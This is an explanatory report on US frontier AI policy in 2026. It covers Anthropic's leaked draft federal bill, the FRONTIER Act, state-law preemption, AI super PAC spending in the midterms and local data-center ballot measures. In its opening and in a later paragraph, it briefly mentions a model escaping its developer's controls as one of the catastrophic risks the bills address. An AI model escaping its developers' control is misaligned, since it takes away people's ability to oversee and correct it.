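On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft turned proposals the company had promoted since June into legal language. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

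SB 53 uses the same numbers to define the disasters that a company must plan for, however distant. Anthropic's draft instead uses them to determine when officials may act, and it also requires the danger to be imminent. A model that could help someone build a weapon might not meet that test until someone tried to use it.

Safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Both bills require outside evaluators. FRONTIER sets standards and licensing requirements for them, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for their work. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would then compete to offer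 the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. That omission may matter less than the imminence test, because by then a judge would already have found a danger of mass casualties or enormous damage.

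Both bills would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but not child-safety laws. Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that the draft would therefore probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. With those state laws overridden and the Commerce Department unable to set standards, only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

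The draft was stronger than FRONTIER in a few places. Hashim credits it with better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. The draft's evaluators would also have assessed catastrophic risk itself, whereas auditors in Illinois only check whether a company follows its own plan.

Anthropic also had a reason to want a judge involved, since the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models in June and a court hearing protects developers from arbitrary orders. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, argued that Anthropic now feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to restrain everyone. Congress could have let an emergency order take effect immediately and required a quick hearing afterward, which would have protected developers without leaving a dangerous model in use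 while the court deliberated.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company had shared the draft with only a few offices and that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise it. Organisations that had supported SB 53, a state disclosure law, together a year earlier, including Anthropic and Encode, were now split over what states should give up for a federal law.

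### One national standard or state laws

The case for a national standard is much stronger for frontier models than for most uses of AI. Because a developer sells the same model throughout the country, the strictest state can set the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. Federal officials also have classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, which a state emergency office lacks.

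Supporters weaken this case when they exaggerate the patchwork. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, referred to "over 1,000 AI-related laws" in the institute's *AI moratorium removed from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ in 99-1 Senate vote*. On the same day, Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 laws in force and nearly 1,000 more under consideration. Many of these concern deepfakes, chatbots or hiring, and the three frontier AI laws share much of their text.

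The states' simpler argument is that their laws exist, while Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes while states had acted. States can also try rules that the federal government has not, such as Illinois's yearly audits, and their attorneys general can enforce the law when a federal administration doesn't want to.

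A bill like FRONTIER partly addresses that argument, because it would replace state laws with federal duties and its preemption would expire after three years. But three years is a long time in AI, and a federal agency might enforce the duties weakly. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time". Congress could let an agency update the standards, or it could set minimum rules and let states exceed them. The second option would protect states better but give companies less reason to support the bill.

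Preemption is also the main thing supporters of strong rules can offer in negotiations. Thierer said in October that Congress would not reach a compromise unless Cantwell became serious about preempting state frontier AI laws. Democrats may get no federal law if they reject all preemption, but if they accept it in exchange for a weak law, they give up their best means of getting a stronger one.

### After the November elections

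Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026 and take over in January. They plan bills on independent testing of advanced AI, companies' liability for harm, and electricity costs near data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Committee chairs will be able to call AI executives to testify under oath, and Casar has already demanded that they do so.

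Trump can still veto those bills, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Democrats could add AI rules to bills that must pass every year, the method Republicans tried with the defence bill in 2025. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, thought legislation was much more likely than people expected, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

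State laws stand to benefit from this stalemate. From January, Democratic leaders can keep a simple moratorium from reaching a vote. Some Democrats might accept preemption in exchange for stricter federal rules, but Trump can veto those rules. Republican leaders control the floor until January, and in October some Democrats feared that they would use those last weeks to push through their own bill. On 1 December, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed AI guardrails and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Waiting would leave SB 53 in force but no federal frontier AI law.

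## Campaign money and the 2026 elections

Political groups concerned with AI rules spent more than $70 million on the 2026 congressional elections, and those that wanted stricter rules spent more than those that wanted lighter ones. In close races, most candidates backed by the lighter-rules groups lost. Most Republicans backed by the stricter-rules groups also lost, in a very bad year for their party. Hardly any voters named AI as their most important issue, although a majority told exit pollsters that AI and data centers had played a large part in their vote.

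### How much AI mattered to voters

In the state elections of November 2025, voters cared most about the economy. About six in ten New Jersey voters called their utility bills a "major problem", according to WHYY's *In Election 2025, the economy's still the main thing* (2025). Data centers use a lot of electricity, so candidates could connect them to those bills. According to Fortune (2025), the issue seemed to have resonated, but no exit poll had yet shown whether people voted with data centers in mind. Opposition to data centers then grew from 49 percent in an Annenberg poll early in 2026 to 61 percent that summer, according to PBS News.

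AI ranked near the bottom when pollsters asked people for the single most important issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October *New York Times*/Siena poll that let respondents name any issue. Fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers, which tied for 19th place, while 22 percent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent picked AI as the country's most important problem. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that 3 percent chose AI data centers in an NBC News poll. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and AI came last at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

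In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This can be consistent with only one in a hundred putting AI first, because voters could give the same rating to any number of issues. NBC's published results put "crucial or major" factors in one group and "minor factor or not a factor" in the other. *Exit Poll* (Thies, 2026) reports that 74 percent put the Iran war in the higher group, and *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that government corruption and the cost of living also scored higher than AI.

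The subject of the question also matters, and accounts of it differ. Gage describes the 56 percent as referring to "AI and data centers", while Reason refers to "AI data centers". If voters saw the second phrase, many were probably thinking about buildings, water and electricity prices, so the figure is weak evidence of their views on AI models.

Voters can also call an issue a major factor without switching parties over it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted mainly for Republicans. The advocacy group Climate Power publicised another exit poll, by Hart Research, that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats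 gained edge on data center* (2026). However, a party can have an advantage on an issue without gaining votes from it.

Campaigns treated AI as more important than the 1 to 3 percent figures suggest. Technology and AI was the sixth-largest topic of Democratic advertising by spending, just ahead of crime, according to Hashim and colleagues. In almost half of the key battleground races, the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its "redbox", a public web page where a party lists the messages it would like outside groups to use. Republicans also campaigned on the issue, and a super PAC that Trump backed attacked Democrats over their links to data centers. One advertisement in Montana featured the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction.

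A small group of committed voters can also have more influence than its size suggests. Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network, argued that campaigns win by combining groups of "intense voters", even if each group is small. Hashim and colleagues compare AI to gun safety and abortion, which seldom rank among most voters' top five issues but can swing close elections. The comparison is plausible, but those movements spent decades organising their supporters, and voters who care about AI have no similar record yet.

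### The networks and their donors

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs often work in networks, with separate arms for Democrats and Republicans so that each can appeal to its own party.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national law. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to Gage. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also backs it. The network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. An allied group, Alliance for a Better Future, supports Republicans.

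GZERO Media reports that Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which helped elect more than 50 candidates in 2024. Fairshake raised a huge fund, spent heavily against a few critics and rewarded allies in both parties, which gave other politicians good reason to avoid a fight with it. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, whereas AI was already causing widespread anger. A candidate whom the AI industry attacked could therefore hope to gain from the attack.

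Public First launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its Democratic arm is Jobs and Democracy, and its Republican arm is Defending Our Values. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and some of the company's researchers also contributed. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition limits Anthropic's direct role, but if the company pays for a network's lobbying and general advertising, other donors can put more of their money into campaigns. Public First's allies include You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen funds, and Dream NYC, which has donors at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

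Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together concentrated on defeating candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI company employees and two teachers' unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors.

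The main tracker of AI campaign money sorts super PACs into only two groups, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", which makes the unions' involvement easy to miss. Teachers' unions and Anthropic's chief executive appear on the same side. They share some opponents, but Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", and Public First depends on donors from an AI company.

### Why the published totals differ

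Published totals for AI campaign money run from about $72 million to $250 million. The main figures count different things:

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Spending for or against federal candidates by AI-focused super PACs, up to 6 November (Gage) |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending in 68 House and Senate races, from a second tracker |
| $107 million | Money that AI-focused committees had raised by mid-August |
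| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the largest total, but about $170 million of it was cryptocurrency money. The remaining amount, roughly $80 million, matches the $79 million that White's own tracker recorded for AI alone, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Gage's figure still differs by about $7 million, probably because of different lists of committees or late filings.

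*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that by mid-August the AI committees had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million in federal races. Totals of around $110 million are therefore closer to what the groups raised than to what they spent on candidates. GZERO Media credits Leading the Future alone with raising $125 million. That is more than all the AI committees together had reported by August, so it probably includes pledges that donors had not yet paid.

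Leading the Future's three largest gifts totaled $75 million. All groups favoring lighter rules together spent $27.9 million for or against federal candidates, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million when the cycle ended. More than $25 million must have gone to other things, perhaps including staff, state races and general advertising about AI policy. Counting only spending on federal candidates can greatly understate a network's political activity.

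The groups that Gage places on the stricter-rules side spent $44.4 million, about 60 percent more than their opponents, although headlines about AI money often describe an industry spending to avoid regulation.

### The Bores primary in Manhattan

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. Leading the Future had made him its first target in November 2025, when it pledged to stop him. His defeat would have discouraged legislators elsewhere from writing similar laws. Bores used the attack in his campaign, telling Semafor, "They sound terrified that I will stand up to them."

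Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million on Bores's candidacy, according to Sledge. That was more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Stan reports a slightly higher total, with over $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) puts the total at $27 million, with $19 million for him and $8 million against, because it counts more of the groups that supported him. By all three counts, the side that wanted stricter AI rules spent more.

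Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. No AI company had spent heavily to elect Lasher. In his victory speech, he told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

The result is weak evidence that voters rejected AI regulation. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so a voter who wanted strict rules could have chosen either of the top two candidates. Many Democrats probably voted for other reasons, such as housing, experience or endorsements.

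Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, argued that Leading the Future had helped Bores by attacking him. Calvin told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. The timing fits that account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Bores rose because his supporters spent $15 million or more making him better known. Little-known candidates often rise in the polls after such spending. The two effects are hard to separate because the attacks were part of the reason Public First spent so heavily.

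When Axios asked about the defeat, Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto did not claim credit and said only that the network would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". In Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Calvin said that the network entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it much less imposing. Encode campaigns for AI safety laws, so Calvin had good reason to encourage legislators to believe this. But the cost alone limits the threat, because Leading the Future spent $8 million on one House primary and could not have afforded to spend that much against every legislator who supported a frontier AI bill. Axios also reports that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who carried Utah's failed bill against White House opposition, won his race for the state Senate.

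Both networks did well in the other primaries. CNBC reported that of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported, 25 had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's.

### The November results

A super PAC can achieve a high win rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. White shows how much this affected Fairshake's record. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Supporting favorites may still be worth the money, because they may be grateful for the help when they vote in Congress, but their wins don't show whether the spending persuaded any voters.

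The AI networks also avoided most close contests. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, who classified the races using independent ratings. The table leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats and shows the races that Gage names:

| Network | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, for Republicans | Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1st), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1st) | All lost |
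| Leading the Future, for a Democrat | Jared Moskowitz (Florida 25th) | Won |
| Public First, for Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7th), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7th), Scott Wiener (California 11th) | All won |
| Public First, for Republicans | Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35th), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (Florida 25th), Alex Mealer (Texas 9th), Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Only Ricketts won |
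| Tomorrow Together, against | Jon Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden, Rob Bresnahan | All lost |
| Guardrails Alliance, against | Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely, Jimmy Gomez | All lost |

Leading the Future spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in the general election. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on her behalf, according to Stan, nearly half of the network's roughly $10 million in general-election spending. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Alliance for a Better Future supported Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan and Ashley Hinson in Iowa, its three Senate candidates, and all of them lost.

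Gage concludes that Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered, which is true only if Florida's 25th district is not counted as competitive. Leading the Future backed the Democrat there, Moskowitz, who defeated Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. The race is the clearest case in which the two networks opposed each other in November.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together won all 11 of their combined attempts, but that total counts Husted twice. They defeated ten people, nine of them Republicans. The cryptocurrency industry also spent $64 million on Husted's Ohio race, for reasons unrelated to AI, to keep the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate.

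Scott Wiener, who wrote both California frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, also won a seat in Congress. He took California's 11th district, in San Francisco, with Public First's support. Nancy Pelosi, who had criticised SB 1047, represented the city for decades. The seat is safely Democratic, so the national swing and the choice between parties explain little about the result. Wiener had been a prominent state senator for years, and many voters knew him best for housing laws, so his win doesn't show that they were rewarding him for SB 53.

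Wiener and Bores each wrote a leading state AI law and ran for Congress as Democrats in safely Democratic city districts, both with support from Public First. One won and the other narrowly lost. A Democrat who writes a frontier AI law can evidently still reach Congress, though the law does not guarantee a seat.

### Data-center ballot measures

Voters decided 41 local contests about data centers on 3 November, and the side opposing development won 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build, according to Mills. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would also have covered other kinds of development. The contests took place in ten states, and almost half were in Ohio.

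The average margin was 49 points, according to Fortune, so few of the results can have been close. Some of the measures were strict. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor passage describing how voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter. Voters in Perry, Ohio, placed financial and operating conditions on large data center companies that seek tax breaks.

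These local contests overrepresent places with organised opposition, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when residents or officials already disagree about a project. But the CBS exit poll found large majorities against a local data center nationally and in every Senate battleground, so opposition is also widespread in places that haven't voted on it. Opposition is also bipartisan. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that Republican and Democratic areas voted similarly on the measures.

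None of the 41 contests was about safety tests, incident reports or audits. People who opposed data centers mentioned electricity bills, water and the environment, and someone can oppose a data center for those reasons without having an opinion on SB 53.

Some of the opposition to data centers seems to involve AI itself. Brent Buchanan of Cygnal heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some worried they would expand surveillance. Persily thought wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings. In Cygnal's poll, voters placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on. Wanting to restrain AI companies is closer to supporting frontier AI rules than complaining about water is, but a legislator still can't tell from it whether to require an audit or a published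 plan.

Restrictions on data centers could nevertheless affect frontier AI more than some safety laws do. SB 53, for example, does not limit how much computing power a company may use. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in US data center capacity. Restrictions on that scale might slow the training of new models, at least until companies built elsewhere, but they would not require anyone to test a model or report an accident.

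### Did voters punish AI money?

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win, while well-funded groups that favor faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories. The best example is South Carolina, where a network with AI money spent the most. Its candidate was attacked over data centers by the opponent and lost in a state that Republicans had dominated. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) adds that Democrats who took hard lines on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held.

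But Democrats won almost everywhere that year. They gained more than 40 House seats, by Gage's count, and at least seven Senate seats, including their first victory in a Kansas Senate race since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Voters were unhappy about the Iran war, corruption and prices, and many Republicans would have lost whether or not they had taken a position on AI.

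Public First's results provide a rough test of whether voters rewarded support for AI safeguards. All four of its Democrats in the table won, but four of its five Republicans lost. If voters had been rewarding that support, the Republicans should have done well too. The one Republican winner, Ricketts, also had help from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent. The candidate's party predicts these results much better than the source of the money does. With so few races, an effect of a few points could still go undetected.

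The networks' choices of candidate make their records even harder to interpret. All three losing candidates whom Leading the Future supported in close races were Republicans. Tomorrow Together attacked only Republicans, several of them in swing districts, and a group that opposed vulnerable Republicans for unrelated reasons would also have seen many of its targets lose. Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, is the one target whose defeat the national swing can't easily explain. His loss is consistent with a backlash, but a single loss has too many possible causes to establish one.

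Voters also can't punish candidates for AI money they don't know about. Political Bytes (2026), a digest of news reports, noted in February that the networks' advertisements rarely mentioned AI. They were about immigration and health care, and some in Illinois praised Democrats for voting for the Affordable Care Act. The networks evidently expected those subjects to win more votes than AI. Opponents could still tell voters who was paying, as Andrews did in effect with her nickname for Graham, but in most districts few people are likely to have heard.

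The evidence from the Democrats' own advertising is mixed. Candidates in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. Reason reported that Democrats who emphasised data centers tended to do worse than those who did not, and suggested that the message lost its value once Republicans had also turned against data centers. Another possible reason is that Democrats in difficult districts were more willing to try a message that appealed to Republicans. A fair comparison would match candidates in similar districts, which the published one does not appear to do.

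Politicians' changes of position suggest public pressure, but not a clear electoral penalty. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centers before the election. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. An issue can matter a great deal to voters and still decide few races if most candidates have moved to the popular side.

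The results provide little evidence that voters singled out AI money for punishment, but they do show that the Fairshake model is unreliable. Leading the Future started with enormous resources, yet it could not protect the Republicans it backed from the national swing or convincingly claim credit for Bores's defeat. According to Stan, even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

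### What the networks made of it

Leading the Future presented 2026 as an early round, saying it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that the 2028 elections would show "who actually cares". It has more than $20 million left, enough to continue. A network that had expected to win in 2026 would probably say the same after losing, so the statement is better evidence of its plans than of the results.

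Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might". These claims fit the network's Democratic victories. But it had set out to show that both parties could benefit from supporting AI safeguards, and it will start the next Congress without some of the Republicans it backed. Republican allies could matter a great deal, because Democrats will need some Republican votes in the Senate to pass most bills and many more to override a veto by President Trump.

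Guardrails Alliance repeated that it wanted to make AI money politically toxic. To achieve that, it only needs candidates to believe that accepting the industry's support will hurt them more than it helps, even if not every voter cares about AI. A record of 11 wins in 11 attempts is persuasive even to people who know about the Democratic wave.

Hashim doesn't think AI decided many votes but expects members of Congress to fear industry super PACs less than before. That change could help frontier AI bills even if voters didn't have them in mind. It could also be temporary, because Leading the Future's opponents have benefited from one unusually favorable election and have not yet had to defend their candidates in a year when the national mood is against them.
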